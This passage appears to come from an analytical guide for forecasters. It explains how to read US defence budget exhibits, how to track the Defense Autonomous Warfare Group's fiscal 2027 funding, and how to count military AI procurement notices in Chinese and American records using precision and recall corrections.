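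An AI feature in activity 7 is much closer to being fielded than one in activity 3, because the users, the vehicle or network and the support contracts already exist. Activity 8 is an exception to the sequence, because a software project there can reach users without moving to another type of funding. Maven's line was in activity 6, so a reader could not have judged its maturity from the activity number.

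### The detailed exhibits

An analyst can use the program element number to find the R-2, the exhibit that explains the whole line. It describes the work, gives the money by year and summarises what has changed since the last request. An R-2A does the same for each project within the line and lists what the office did last year and plans to do next. The R-3 breaks a project's costs down by contractor or laboratory, often with award dates, and the R-4 is a schedule. Offices generally supply the R-3 and R-4 only from budget activity 4 onwards, so analysts have less to check for early research.

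The P-40 is the equivalent exhibit for a procurement line. It gives quantities and costs by year, and its supporting exhibits can list the manufacturer and the month of first delivery, which is about the closest a budget document comes to a fielding date.

### The entries worth reading first

A budget line with money in the request and zeros in earlier years often funds work that is already under way. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) for Maven shows nothing before fiscal 2020 and $221.2 million for that year. But Maven began in 2017, so its earlier money must have come from somewhere else. An analyst who dated the project from its first R-2 would have been at least two years late. The exhibit's text is a better guide than the zeros, because it should show whether the work is new.

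The R-2 also shows planned funding for four years beyond the request. This is a useful sign of commitment, but the amounts are poor predictions of later funding. The Maven exhibit listed about $45 million a year in planned funding after 2020. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon wants $2.3 billion for Maven's successor system and a related targeting network, according to the Department of War's *Overview* (2026). The two figures cover different things, but that is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

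A second budget line from the same office shows the same pattern without that complication. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) for "Advanced Innovative Technologies" projected that funding would fall from $1.4 billion in fiscal 2019 to $139 million in 2023. The same program element spent $915 million in 2025, and the request for 2027 is $2.6 billion. Offices that build prototypes often plan only for the projects they already have, so a projected decline in funding is weak evidence that the work will end.

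A schedule is most useful when compared with the previous year's. If this year's R-4 lists a user test in late 2027 and last year's listed it in early 2027, the programme slipped by most of a year in twelve months, and its next date deserves little trust.

An office can use the R-2A's section on other programme funding to name the procurement line that will take over its work. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2a, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005), which covers the department's robotics research, has "Not Applicable" there and under acquisition strategy. A forecaster should assume that an office with a buyer would have mentioned it, though somebody may still have intended to buy the robots.

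The strongest single sign in a budget book that a military will field a capability is usually a move from research money to procurement money. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* explains that research money pays for development and testing, including the test articles. A procurement line with a quantity means that officials expect to have something finished enough to buy. For example, the 2027 reconciliation request includes $50 million for one medium-sized uncrewed ship, and anyone can check later whether the Navy got it.

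The rule has exceptions, which are becoming important for autonomous weapons. The same request includes $1.28 billion for 2,000 low-cost cruise missiles under a research line called "Rapid Prototyping Program". That is more missiles than prototyping needs. The quantity is better evidence than the label, so analysts should look for quantities in research lines as well.

### What the request leaves out

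**Changes by Congress.** The following year's R-2 shows some of the changes Congress made to a request. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2023) for one applied research line lists $21.2 million that Congress added in fiscal 2022 for long-endurance autonomous systems that detect sounds at sea. This is weaker evidence of fielding than a Navy request, since the Navy may not have wanted the money enough to ask for it. The same page shows a $4.8 million transfer to the small-business research programmes. Such transfers often explain small differences between a request and the amount an office later reports.

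Congress's net changes to the request for conventional weapons can be modest. The House's defence policy bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise $1.7 billion more than the discretionary request for a selection of major weapon systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A small net figure can result from large cuts and increases that cancel out, so it is a poor guide to changes in any one line. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) compares the committees' changes programme by programme.

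**Continuing resolutions.** Hadley, citing GAO, reports that fiscal 2027 is the 38th year in 50 that the Pentagon has begun under a continuing resolution. These stopgaps normally bar new starts, so a forecast should assume that a requested new production line will start several months late, even if Congress eventually funds it in full.

A stopgap does much more damage to a programme that relied on reconciliation money, because it continues the yearly funding level, which doesn't include that money. The Air Force paid for nearly all of its F-15EX fighters with reconciliation money in fiscal 2026, so it began 2027 with $115 million for them, less than 5 per cent of the $2.65 billion it wanted.

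After Congress grants the money, the Pentagon can move some of it between lines, which is called reprogramming. Only large moves need the agreement of the congressional defence committees. The Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026) lists the amounts Congress approved, which are the baseline for these moves. The Pentagon produced it in late February 2026, nearly five months into the fiscal year. The amount a project actually received appears in the "actuals" column of the R-1 published two years after the request.

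**Merged and renumbered lines.** In 2006 the Pentagon started a research line for robotics and autonomous systems in activity 3, with money from an older robotics line in activity 5. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) shows the old line falling from $31.5 million in fiscal 2005 to nothing in 2009. Adding up the old line, the new one and a third for the same programme shows that robotics money still fell by almost half between 2006 and 2007, and that some of the work had moved to an earlier stage of research. A reader who looked at each line separately could mistake the old one for a cancellation and the new one for a fresh start.

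### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Pentagon set up the group in 2025 to take over from Replicator, a Biden-era effort to field thousands of cheap drones. The group's budget line has nearly all of these problems.

In mid-2025, the fiscal 2026 request became the first to show autonomy as its own category, at $13.4 billion, with another $3.1 billion for counter-drone systems. A forecaster could infer that the Pentagon's leaders had made autonomy a priority, but could tell much less from the category about which systems would arrive. The supporting pages gave little detail, and the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel said that some of it came late and some never came (Breaking Defense, 2025).

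In April 2026, the R-1 listed $225.9 million for the group in fiscal 2026 and a request of $54.6 billion for 2027, about 242 times as much. That one line made up almost a sixth of the Pentagon's research request. Only $1 billion of it was discretionary. The other $53.6 billion, or 98 per cent, depended on a reconciliation bill that did not exist. According to a footnote in the *Overview*, the request assumed that Congress would pass one.

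On the first day, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* called the prospects for further reconciliation bills dim because of the coming elections. In the same article, the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, said the Pentagon used reconciliation because the money stays available for longer and suits one-off increases and technology that changes quickly. Those are sensible reasons, but the Pentagon had also put the group's money where Congress could most easily leave it out.

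The growth was also much smaller than it looked, because the line had swallowed many others. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covered "all unmanned efforts", including training and sustainment. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* divides it like this:

| Part of the $53.6 billion | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defence against drones | $14.4 billion |
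| Logistics in contested areas | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion |
| Personnel, exercises and training | $4.3 billion |

Collaborative autonomy, the software that lets drones work together, is the part most relevant to AI and accounts for 8 per cent of the money.

A comparison with fiscal 2026 should therefore use the whole category. The *Overview* lists $54.0 billion for autonomous systems and $20.6 billion for counter-drone work in 2027, a total of $74.6 billion, against $16.5 billion requested for 2026. Without the reconciliation line, the 2027 total is $21.0 billion. If the Pentagon defined the categories the same way in both years, the request without that line grew by about 27 per cent, which is a large increase but far smaller than the headline one.

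The whole line was in budget activity 4, prototypes, even though the largest part of it was for buying equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, said research money suited a technology that changes in weeks and that the military would not be buying one fixed design. Hurst said the money was going into "existing systems and technologies" (DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026)). The Pentagon did not plan the usual move to procurement money, so a forecaster could not rely on that move as a signal.

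In April, it was reasonable to forecast that the group might get close to $54.6 billion if a reconciliation bill passed and roughly $1 billion if it didn't, with little chance of an amount in between. The request was good evidence of what the administration wanted but poor evidence of how many drones units would have by the end of 2027.

In June 2026, the second branch became much more likely. Senate appropriators cast doubt on another defence reconciliation bill (Novelly (2026), *‘A terrible risk’*). The House Appropriations Committee gave the group $1 billion in its bill, which matched the discretionary request exactly and replaced none of the rest of the request. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, then said the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending (Smith (2026), *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). His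 remark was a reason to allow for a middle outcome, in which the department finds several billion dollars elsewhere in the budget.

By the end of October 2026, Congress had passed the stopgap, but neither chamber had made real progress on reconciliation. Judging by the column totals in the R-1, the group's $225.9 million for 2026 appears to have come from the 2025 reconciliation law. If so, the stopgap gave the group almost no funding to continue, and it would have had to rely on what remained of the 2025 money. A good deal may have remained, since the Pentagon had obligated only half of that law's funds after almost a year, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Golden Dome, the planned missile shield, was still using the law's money in November (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

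On 14 October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion through reconciliation, as a one-time investment. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion request. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* lists the whole $53.6 billion as reconciliation money, so the two are probably the same request, and adding them would count the money twice. A forecaster should have left the estimate unchanged, because a repeated request with no bill behind it adds almost no new evidence.

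After the November 2026 elections, Defense One ran a story on what a Democratic Congress might cancel. A bill that relied on Republican votes would probably have to pass before the new members took their seats in January. The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee then released its draft, *Defense, 2027*, which provides an "additional" $3 billion for the group, to build more of the drone work into the regular budget. It isn't clear whether the $3 billion includes the $1 billion already requested.

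| Fiscal 2027 | Amount for the group | Share of the $54.6 billion request |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary request | $1 billion | 1.8% |
| House committee bill | $1 billion | 1.8% |
| Senate draft, if the $3 billion is the total | $3 billion | 5.5% |
| Senate draft, if it comes on top of the request | $4 billion | 7.3% |

The Senate draft is also good evidence of what appropriators most wanted to fund once the money had to come from the regular budget. They moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the yearly bill. The draft has $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, compared with the $43.4 billion in reconciliation money that the administration had requested to start them. Golden Dome got $9.4 billion of the $17.5 billion requested (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The group got $3 billion of its $53.6 billion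 request, and a separate counter-drone task force got $2 billion more. A forecaster who had given every reconciliation line the same odds would have missed that drones did far worse than missiles.

None of this was law by late November. The text was still a draft committee print "in preparation for markup" (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026)), and the stopgap remained in force. Final bills usually fall between the two chambers' figures, which would give the group $1 billion to $4 billion, or 2 to 7 per cent of the administration's request. Even $1 billion would be more than four times its 2026 funding. That could pay for larger trials and perhaps the first units to use collaborative drones, but not for the "hundreds of thousands" of attack drones that Hegseth spoke of in October, which the services would have to fund mostly from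 their own budget lines.

The result may be hard to find in next year's books. The Senate committee spread its $3 billion across the services, so much of it could appear under Army, Navy and Air Force numbers rather than under 0604539D8Z. The committee's summary calls the office the "Defense Autonomous Working Group", so a search for the proper name would miss it. The most lasting change may be a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, which the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed letting the Pentagon set up. Such a command would give the drones a permanent user with its own reasons to ask for money every year.

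## How to count AI requests across thousands of notices

One notice or budget line is evidence about one capability. A forecaster also needs to know how common such requests are, such as whether one Chinese unit wants software for drone swarms or fifty do, and whether the number is rising. This requires counting requests across thousands of documents, and the count can change several-fold depending on the rule for what qualifies as AI.

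The best-documented counts cover Chinese notices. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has published three studies of PLA procurement documents. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) identified 343 AI contracts among 66,207 records from 2020. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 and focuses mainly on who supplies the PLA. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses more than 9,000 RFPs from the same two years to examine what the PLA wants.

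### From a pile of notices to a number

The first step is to collect the notices, and later steps cannot repair gaps in the collection. Of the 66,207 records from 2020, 16,294 were confidential or secret, and CSET had little more than a title for each of those. The 2023–24 award collection lacks a set of contracts from January to April 2023, so a monthly chart starts too low and exaggerates the growth that follows.

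Next the analyst removes duplicates, because one purchase can produce a requirement, a bid solicitation, a correction and an award. The 2020 records include 10,691 solicitations, 12,931 inquiries and 21,086 awards, and many of them probably concern the same purchases. Fedasiuk and colleagues avoided most of this problem by counting only awards. An analyst who wants to count requests has to group the notices by project, using the project number where there is one and the buyer, title and date where there isn't. CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning* has project numbers for only some of the 343 notices. Companies also have to be grouped. When McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, the number of suppliers with at least two contracts fell from 439 to 338.

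A keyword filter then reduces the notices to a number that people can read. Fedasiuk's team searched the titles of 18,354 public awards for 14 broad terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm" and "learning", and got 523 hits. They read these and removed 180, including contracts for automatic drilling equipment and for military education, which had matched "learning".

Their idea of AI was still broad. They kept off-the-shelf drones, automatic weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, partly because Chinese engineers often use the same words for unmanned and autonomous systems. One contract on their list pays for research that includes algorithms to calculate a projectile's penetration depth from seismic waves. A forecaster interested in machine learning would probably have rejected it.

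By 2025 CSET was using a language model for much of the reading. McFaul and colleagues used hundreds of Chinese keywords to find candidate notices. They then classified each notice's title with a second keyword list and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare the notice with a written definition. The team accepted the result when the two methods agreed and had a person decide when they disagreed. Probasco and colleagues used the same method on the RFPs.

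The definition covers anything that may involve developing or deploying AI-enabled systems, hardware that may contain or support them, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. It excludes medical systems. The second keyword list is even broader, since it counts a title as AI-related if it contains "software", "data", "server" or "simulation". People checked only the titles on which the keywords and the model disagreed, so a contract for an ordinary database could enter the count if the model also rated it as probably AI-related. The keywords could also exclude relevant contracts. "Warehouse" marks a title as not AI, although the 2021 study had counted a "smart communications warehouse" for the Rocket Force.

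Sorting the notices by task is the least reliable step. Fedasiuk's team used seven groups and an "other" category. They put 121 contracts under intelligent and autonomous vehicles, 63 under intelligence and surveillance, 38 under maintenance and logistics, and 29 under information and electronic warfare. They checked their labels with Elicit, an AI research assistant, which agreed in only 50 per cent of cases. A team member then reviewed the disagreements, changed some of the human labels and ran Elicit again. Agreement rose to 62 per cent, partly because some human labels had been changed to match Elicit's.

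Autonomous vehicles lead by enough that they would stay first even if many contracts were mislabelled, but the difference between 38 and 29 could disappear. The paper's conclusion also states that a plurality of the PLA's equipment contracts relate to information operations and the electromagnetic spectrum, but that group makes up 8 per cent of AI contracts in the paper's own count, so the counts are safer to quote than the conclusion.

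Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task because some RFPs gave too little detail and others covered several tasks. That was probably wise, given how often Elicit and the 2021 authors disagreed. But when Probasco and colleagues report "numerous" requests for ways to detect American ships and submarines, a reader can't tell whether that means a dozen or several hundred.

### Precision, recall and the corrected count

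Every filter makes two kinds of mistake, and an analyst needs a rate for each. **Precision** is the share of flagged notices that really are about AI. **Recall** is the share of all the AI notices in the pile that the filter flagged. A longer keyword list usually raises recall and lowers precision. With both rates, the analyst can correct the raw count:

corrected count = notices flagged × precision ÷ recall

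Multiplying by precision removes the false hits, and dividing by recall adds back the notices that the filter missed.

In an invented example, a filter flags 1,000 notices out of 50,000. The analyst reads a random 200 of the flagged notices and finds that 160 are about AI, so precision is 80 per cent and the filter has caught about 800 AI notices. The analyst then reads a random 1,000 of the 49,000 rejected notices and finds eight about AI, or 0.8 per cent, which implies about 390 among all the rejected notices. The total is therefore about 1,190 and recall is 800 ÷ 1,190, or 67 per cent. The formula gives the same total, 1,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.67. The raw count of 1,000 was too low because the filter missed about 390 AI notices and wrongly flagged only about 200 others.

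The estimate of missed notices rests on only eight AI notices found in the sample of rejects, so the filter could plausibly have missed between 170 and 770, which puts the total between 970 and 1,570. Measuring recall takes a lot of work because AI notices are rare among the rejects. An analyst can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely, for example among notices that matched a keyword but that the model rejected, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

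In 2021, 343 of the keyword search's 523 hits concerned AI, a precision of 66 per cent. Its recall is unknown because nobody on the team read the other 17,831 public awards, and the search could have missed AI contracts with vague titles. If 1 per cent of the unread awards concerned AI, there would be 178 more AI contracts, and the AI share of public awards would be 2.8 per cent instead of the published 1.9.

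Outsiders can test the precision of that study but not its recall, because CSET released the 343 notices it kept but not the thousands it rejected. The 2026 study is even harder to test, because Probasco and colleagues omit references to individual RFPs, which they say are sensitive and no longer online, though they invite researchers to contact them. McFaul and colleagues checked a subset of contracts by hand and judged the model's annotation accurate, but readers would need an error rate to correct their count of 2,857.

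Newer models than GPT-4.1-mini would probably make fewer mistakes. But changing models partway through a series can create a jump in the count, so the new model has to reclassify the old documents.

### What the Chinese counts show

| | Fedasiuk and colleagues | McFaul and colleagues | Probasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 343 contract awards | 2,857 award notices | More than 9,000 RFPs |
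| Period | April to November 2020 | 2023 and 2024 | 2023 and 2024 |
| First filter | 14 keywords in titles | Hundreds of keywords | Same method as 2025 |
| Final decision | The authors | Keywords and a language model, with a person settling disagreements | Same method as 2025 |
| Main limit for a forecaster | No estimate of what the search missed | Gap in early 2023; suppliers, not capabilities | No evidence of adoption |

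In 2020, AI accounted for 1.9 per cent of all public awards made by the PLA and its suppliers, and 5 per cent of those made by the five service branches. The branches made 188 of the 343 AI awards, and state-owned arms makers and research institutes made most of the rest. A missile company that buys an image-recognition module is further from fielding anything than a naval unit that buys the same module, so a forecaster should count the two groups' awards separately.

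Raw counts of AI contracts partly reflect how much a branch publishes, and dividing by its total number of public contracts removes most of that effect. The Air Force awarded only ten AI contracts, from which the study concluded that it appeared "much less interested" in buying AI than the Ground Force or the Navy. But those ten were 5.0 per cent of its 199 public contracts, slightly more than the Navy's 4.6 per cent. The Ground Force had the highest share of the three, at 8.5 per cent.

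The contracts were small in both periods, averaging about $240,000 in 2020 (among those that gave a value) and about $256,000 in 2023–24. Sums like these fit trials and components better than equipment for a whole force.

McFaul and colleagues found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one AI award. Of the 338 that had won two or more, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, though some may have undisclosed ties. One was iFlytek Digital, a speech-recognition firm that won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. Repeat orders from a firm with a working product are better evidence of future use than a one-off university study.

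The number of AI awards made between May and December rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The published figure is 16 per cent, perhaps because the increase was divided by the 2024 number. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 per cent. This is only modest evidence of growing interest, because we can't tell whether AI's share grew without a total for all PLA awards in each year.

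The RFPs are the most detailed of the three sources. The PLA asked for AI for use on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyber operations. One request sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others sought software to predict political events from news and social media, tools to make and detect deepfakes, and ways to counter American satellites. Most budgets were small and the deadlines short, which suggests that the projects were trials.

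Probasco and colleagues say their set includes no classified documents or requests for major weapons systems, and cannot show whether any request led to a working product that the PLA adopted. They also left most robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites for later papers, so the small number of drones in this paper doesn't show that the PLA wants few of them. They weren't sure that every cyber operations system they counted used AI, and they chose to include doubtful cases that involved large amounts of data. The study is therefore good evidence of what the PLA asks for, but it provides almost no evidence of how much a request raises the chance of fielding.

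Dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 RFPs gives about a third, but that would be the share of requests that become contracts only if each award had been matched to its own request. CSET uses "RFP" for statements of procurement intent and requests for quotations as well as open tenders, so one project may appear several times among the 9,000.

Comparing the studies over time is just as risky, because the second used a much wider rule, covered a different mix of buyers and had some months missing. Together they imply an apparent near-tripling, from about 43 AI awards a month in 2020 to 119 a month in 2023–24. A different provider's count shows how much the rule matters. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) flagged 1,617 tenders in more than 850,000 PLA records since 2020, using two Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". That is 0.2 per cent, about a tenth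 of the share CSET found among public awards.

### Six answers for American spending

US totals vary even more, although the budget documents are public. Bloomberg Government, a commercial service that tracks federal spending, searched the Pentagon's fiscal 2021 research request for more than a dozen AI keywords. According to Stanford University's yearly data survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, 305 of the 7,057 entries mentioned AI or machine learning, and together they were worth $5.0 billion. (Bloomberg calls these entries "budget activities", but they are individual projects, not the eight stages in the R-1.) The Pentagon's own figure for the same year was $841 million, about a sixth as much.

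The AI Index attributes the gap to the difficulty of deciding where an AI system ends. If an office adds AI to a drone, the keyword method can count the whole drone. The five largest entries in Bloomberg's count total $1.03 billion. Judging by their titles, only Project Maven, at $250 million, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (then the Pentagon's AI office), at $132 million, existed mainly for AI. The other $649 million was for an Army prototyping programme, work on countering weapons of mass destruction, and supercomputers.

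The Pentagon's lower number may be wrong, because it depends on officials recognising and reporting their own AI work. A House committee report on the fiscal 2021 defence policy act had GAO assess how well they did so. The Congressional Research Service arrived at a figure in between, $2.5 billion for fiscal 2021, according to The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI*.

Adding two search words can change the result as much as changing the analyst. In *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, Cornillie searched the budget request for five keywords, including "machine learning" and "neural network", and found 346 activities worth $4.0 billion. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" raised the total to 678 activities worth more than $7.9 billion.

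The gap persisted the following year. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon to spend $874 million on artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2021) reports the department's own figure for fiscal 2022, while Deltek, a market research firm, counted $4.3 billion for programmes with AI components, according to MeriTalk.

| Fiscal year | Pentagon's own figure | Outside counts |
|---|---|---|
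| 2020 | $927 million | $4.0 billion with five keywords; $7.9 billion with "autonomy" and "autonomous" added |
| 2021 | $841 million | $2.5 billion (Congressional Research Service); $5.0 billion (Bloomberg Government) |
| 2022 | $874 million | $4.3 billion (Deltek) |

The fiscal 2027 request is far larger, and its total depends even more on the definition of AI. A narrow count might include only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy. Adding the $46 billion for AI computing gives $50.5 billion. Adding everything else the Pentagon lists under autonomous systems and defence against drones gives $120.6 billion, about 27 times the narrow count, if none of the categories overlap.

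None of these 2027 totals is comparable with Bloomberg's $5.0 billion. Bloomberg counted an ordinary research request, whereas the 2027 totals include equipment purchases and are mostly reconciliation money.

One solution is to publish separate figures for programmes directly about AI and for AI-related work inside other programmes. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*, from the office that coordinates federal computing research, does this for civilian agencies, listing $912 million and $590.5 million respectively in the fiscal 2021 request. It states that its totals are comparable only with its own earlier ones. The narrow kind of figure is more useful for forecasting military AI software, and the wide kind for forecasting how many AI-enabled vehicles and weapons a force could afford.

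### Counting documents or counting money

Counting documents gives a $1,300 alarm the same weight as a $3 million drone-data platform, the smallest and largest of the 2020 Chinese AI contracts with known values. Adding up contract values instead lets a few large purchases hide everything else. The two methods can give opposite answers to a question such as who supplies the PLA with AI. In the McFaul data, companies without declared state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned enterprises or research institutions did. But state-owned enterprises won contracts worth $242.9 million, more than twice as much as those companies did, because the average contract won by a state-owned enterprise was over four times as large.

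Money totals are also less complete. About 27 per cent of the 2023–24 award notices gave no value. The value was missing for 36 per cent of awards to research institutions and 21 per cent of awards to state-owned enterprises. A total in dollars therefore understates university work, which is furthest from fielding.

Analysts sometimes use AI's share of contracts to estimate its share of spending. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That is 1.9 per cent of an equipment budget of about $86 billion. AI's share of public contracts was also 1.9 per cent, so the estimate appears to assume that its share of the money was the same. Public AI contracts with a stated value totalled only about $49 million over eight months. Adjusting for contracts without values and for a full year raises that to about $120 million, or a thirteenth of the estimate.

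The paper calls $1.6 billion a floor because research money and secret projects would add to it. But it also describes the AI contracts as noticeably small. If they are smaller than the PLA's average contract, AI's share of the money is below 1.9 per cent and $1.6 billion may be too high, so the figure is better treated as a rough guess than a floor. The paper's conclusion that China's spending was probably on par with America's is rougher still, since the American estimate alone can vary sixfold depending on the definition used.

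In the United States, the number of defence AI projects and the spending on them diverged in 2021. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that the Pentagon's AI efforts had grown by about 50 per cent in a year, to more than 600, while the spending figure it gives rose by only 4 per cent. Either many small projects had started or more offices had begun to report theirs. The Congressional Research Service had already counted about 600 projects for the previous year's budget, so better reporting or a change of definition is at least as likely as a surge in small projects.

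Contract records produce another set of totals. Bloomberg added up transactions whose titles or descriptions contained any of more than 100 keywords and found that the federal government spent $1.8 billion on AI contracts in fiscal 2020, including $1.4 billion by the Pentagon. Deltek found nearly $1 billion of federal spending for 2020, according to VentureBeat's *U.S. agencies are increasing their investments in AI*. Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government* counted only contracts whose description contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and found 663 in five years. The category that accounted for more than 95 per cent of the money came to just over $1 billion, so the five-year total was smaller than Bloomberg's for fiscal 2020 alone.

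A forecaster can better estimate how many units are trying something by counting documents, and whether anyone intends to buy it at scale by adding up the money. Listing the largest awards separately helps readers see whether a rise in the total came from one contract or from hundreds.

Whichever measure forecasters pick, they have to fix the definition before they forecast. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* asked people to predict research contract spending for the second half of 2021, and counted a contract as AI if Bloomberg had included it in its AI market. This rule made it possible to settle the question, but it also meant that forecasters were partly predicting how Bloomberg would classify contracts.

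### When everything becomes AI

When a term attracts money, people start applying it to projects that have hardly changed. Counted by the same keywords, the Pentagon's request for AI research appeared to almost triple in one year, from 123 activities worth $1.4 billion in fiscal 2019 to 346 worth $4.0 billion in fiscal 2020. Cornillie suspected that some of the rise was "AI-washing", in which officials describe existing work as AI to improve their chances of funding.

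He tested this by checking the same projects' descriptions from a year earlier. Of the 346 activities, 92 were new and 254 had existed before. More than 70 of the 254 had no recognisable AI component in the fiscal 2019 request but gained AI wording in 2020. He noted that some of these offices may really have added machine learning to older tools.

His figures suggest that the change in wording was wider than that. Only 123 activities matched the keywords in 2019, so at least 131 of the 254 older ones must have started matching in 2020. If more than 70 of them had no AI in 2019, the others, up to about 60, may have been doing AI work under different names, which the keywords would have missed in 2019 and caught in 2020. Both effects inflate measured growth, the first by lowering precision and the second by raising recall. New activities explain only $1 billion of the $2.6 billion increase.

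Suppose the filter from the invented example flags 1,000 notices in its first year and 1,600 in its second. Recall stays at 67 per cent, but precision falls from 80 to 50 per cent because offices have started to put "AI" in the titles of ordinary software projects. The formula gives a corrected count of about 1,190 in both years, so the 60 per cent rise in the raw count comes entirely from the change in vocabulary.

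The AI Index warns that vendors may also add keywords to their bids, so that contracts with a small AI component end up in the totals. In China, PLA leaders have made "intelligentized" warfare a goal, which gives units and suppliers a reason to use the word "intelligent", one of CSET's 14 search terms in 2021.

The pressure in Washington to relabel work as AI is probably stronger now than it was in 2019. The White House issued two major AI directives within two weeks in mid-2026, according to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), and offices that want money have an incentive to cite them. The order to replace "AI" with "SI" tends to lower keyword counts. An analyst who adds "superintelligence" to the keyword list should run the old and new lists on the same months to see how much of any change comes from the list.

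Cornillie could test for relabelling because most budget projects can be tracked from one year to the next. Each solicitation is a new document, so an analyst who counts notices has to read a new random sample every year and measure precision again.

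## What the public record leaves out

The American and Chinese armed forces both keep a good part of their buying out of public view. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the visible share, which is the part of a state's demand for AI that an outsider could find in published documents. The estimate matters most when a search finds nothing. An empty search is strong evidence that nobody is buying if nearly every request is public, but very weak evidence if most requests are secret.

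### Secret money in the American budget

The Pentagon publishes the size of its classified research budget but not its contents. In the R-1 for fiscal 2027, the Department of War requests $58.7 billion for "Classified Programs", all of it discretionary. That is 27 per cent of the discretionary research request, up from 22 per cent of what Congress enacted for 2026. The share falls to 17 per cent if the total includes reconciliation money, but the 27 per cent figure is safer because most of that money may never arrive.

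The secret share varies widely between the services. The Army's secret research comes to $512 million, or 2.7 per cent of its request. This includes $33 million for applied research, $81 million for advanced technology development and $261 million for prototypes, categories that show how far along the work is but not what it is. Finding no trace of an AI project in the Army's books is therefore fairly strong evidence that the Army has no such project, and much stronger evidence than the same result would be for the Air Force.

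The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026), which lists equipment purchases, has at least $31.5 billion in classified rows, or 12 per cent of the discretionary request. A single Air Force row accounts for $27.2 billion of that. It appears under "Other base maintenance and support equipment" and makes up four-fifths of that heading. Other rows have public titles that don't show what the money would buy. The Air Force requests $5.1 billion for a "Special Update Program", up from $1.5 billion in 2026, and the Space Force requests $2.0 billion for "Special Space Activities". Counting those two as classified raises the share to 15 per cent.

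Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* reports that $52.3 billion of the Air Force department's 2027 request will go to other agencies, much of it for secret intelligence programmes. The magazine's table shows classified spending by the Air Force and Space Force rising by $19.8 billion in a year, to $74.3 billion. Its text gives a rise of nearly $9 billion, which matches the Air Force alone. The $52.3 billion and $74.3 billion totals probably overlap, so an analyst shouldn't add them. Some of the money surely pays for AI, but a lot of it may go to agencies that will never supply a combat unit.

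Secret acquisition funding was already concentrated in the Air Force in fiscal 2010, when the service had more than 80 per cent of a $35.8 billion request, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Black Budget Boom*. The equivalent request for 2027 is at least $90 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

Congress's changes to classified programmes are secret too. The joint statement on the fiscal 2026 appropriation, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, leaves them to a classified annex. The public totals did change, though. The Department of Defense requested $43.9 billion for classified research in fiscal 2026, but a year later the R-1 listed $37.2 billion for the same year. Congress may have cut classified programmes, or the Pentagon may have moved some of them into unclassified budget lines. Outside summaries can omit classified programmes altogether, as the Congressional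 Research Service's report on major weapons does.

### Locked attachments, closed consortia and late data

Even an unclassified purchase can be hard to assess, because a contracting officer can post a notice publicly on SAM.gov and lock the technical attachment, as the Army did with its statement of need for NGC2. An analyst can still count the notice, but has only a title and a paragraph from which to judge whether it concerns AI. There seems to be no published figure for how many AI notices have locked files. An analyst could estimate the share from a random sample. If 30 of 100 sampled notices had them, the true share would probably be between about 20 and 40 per cent.

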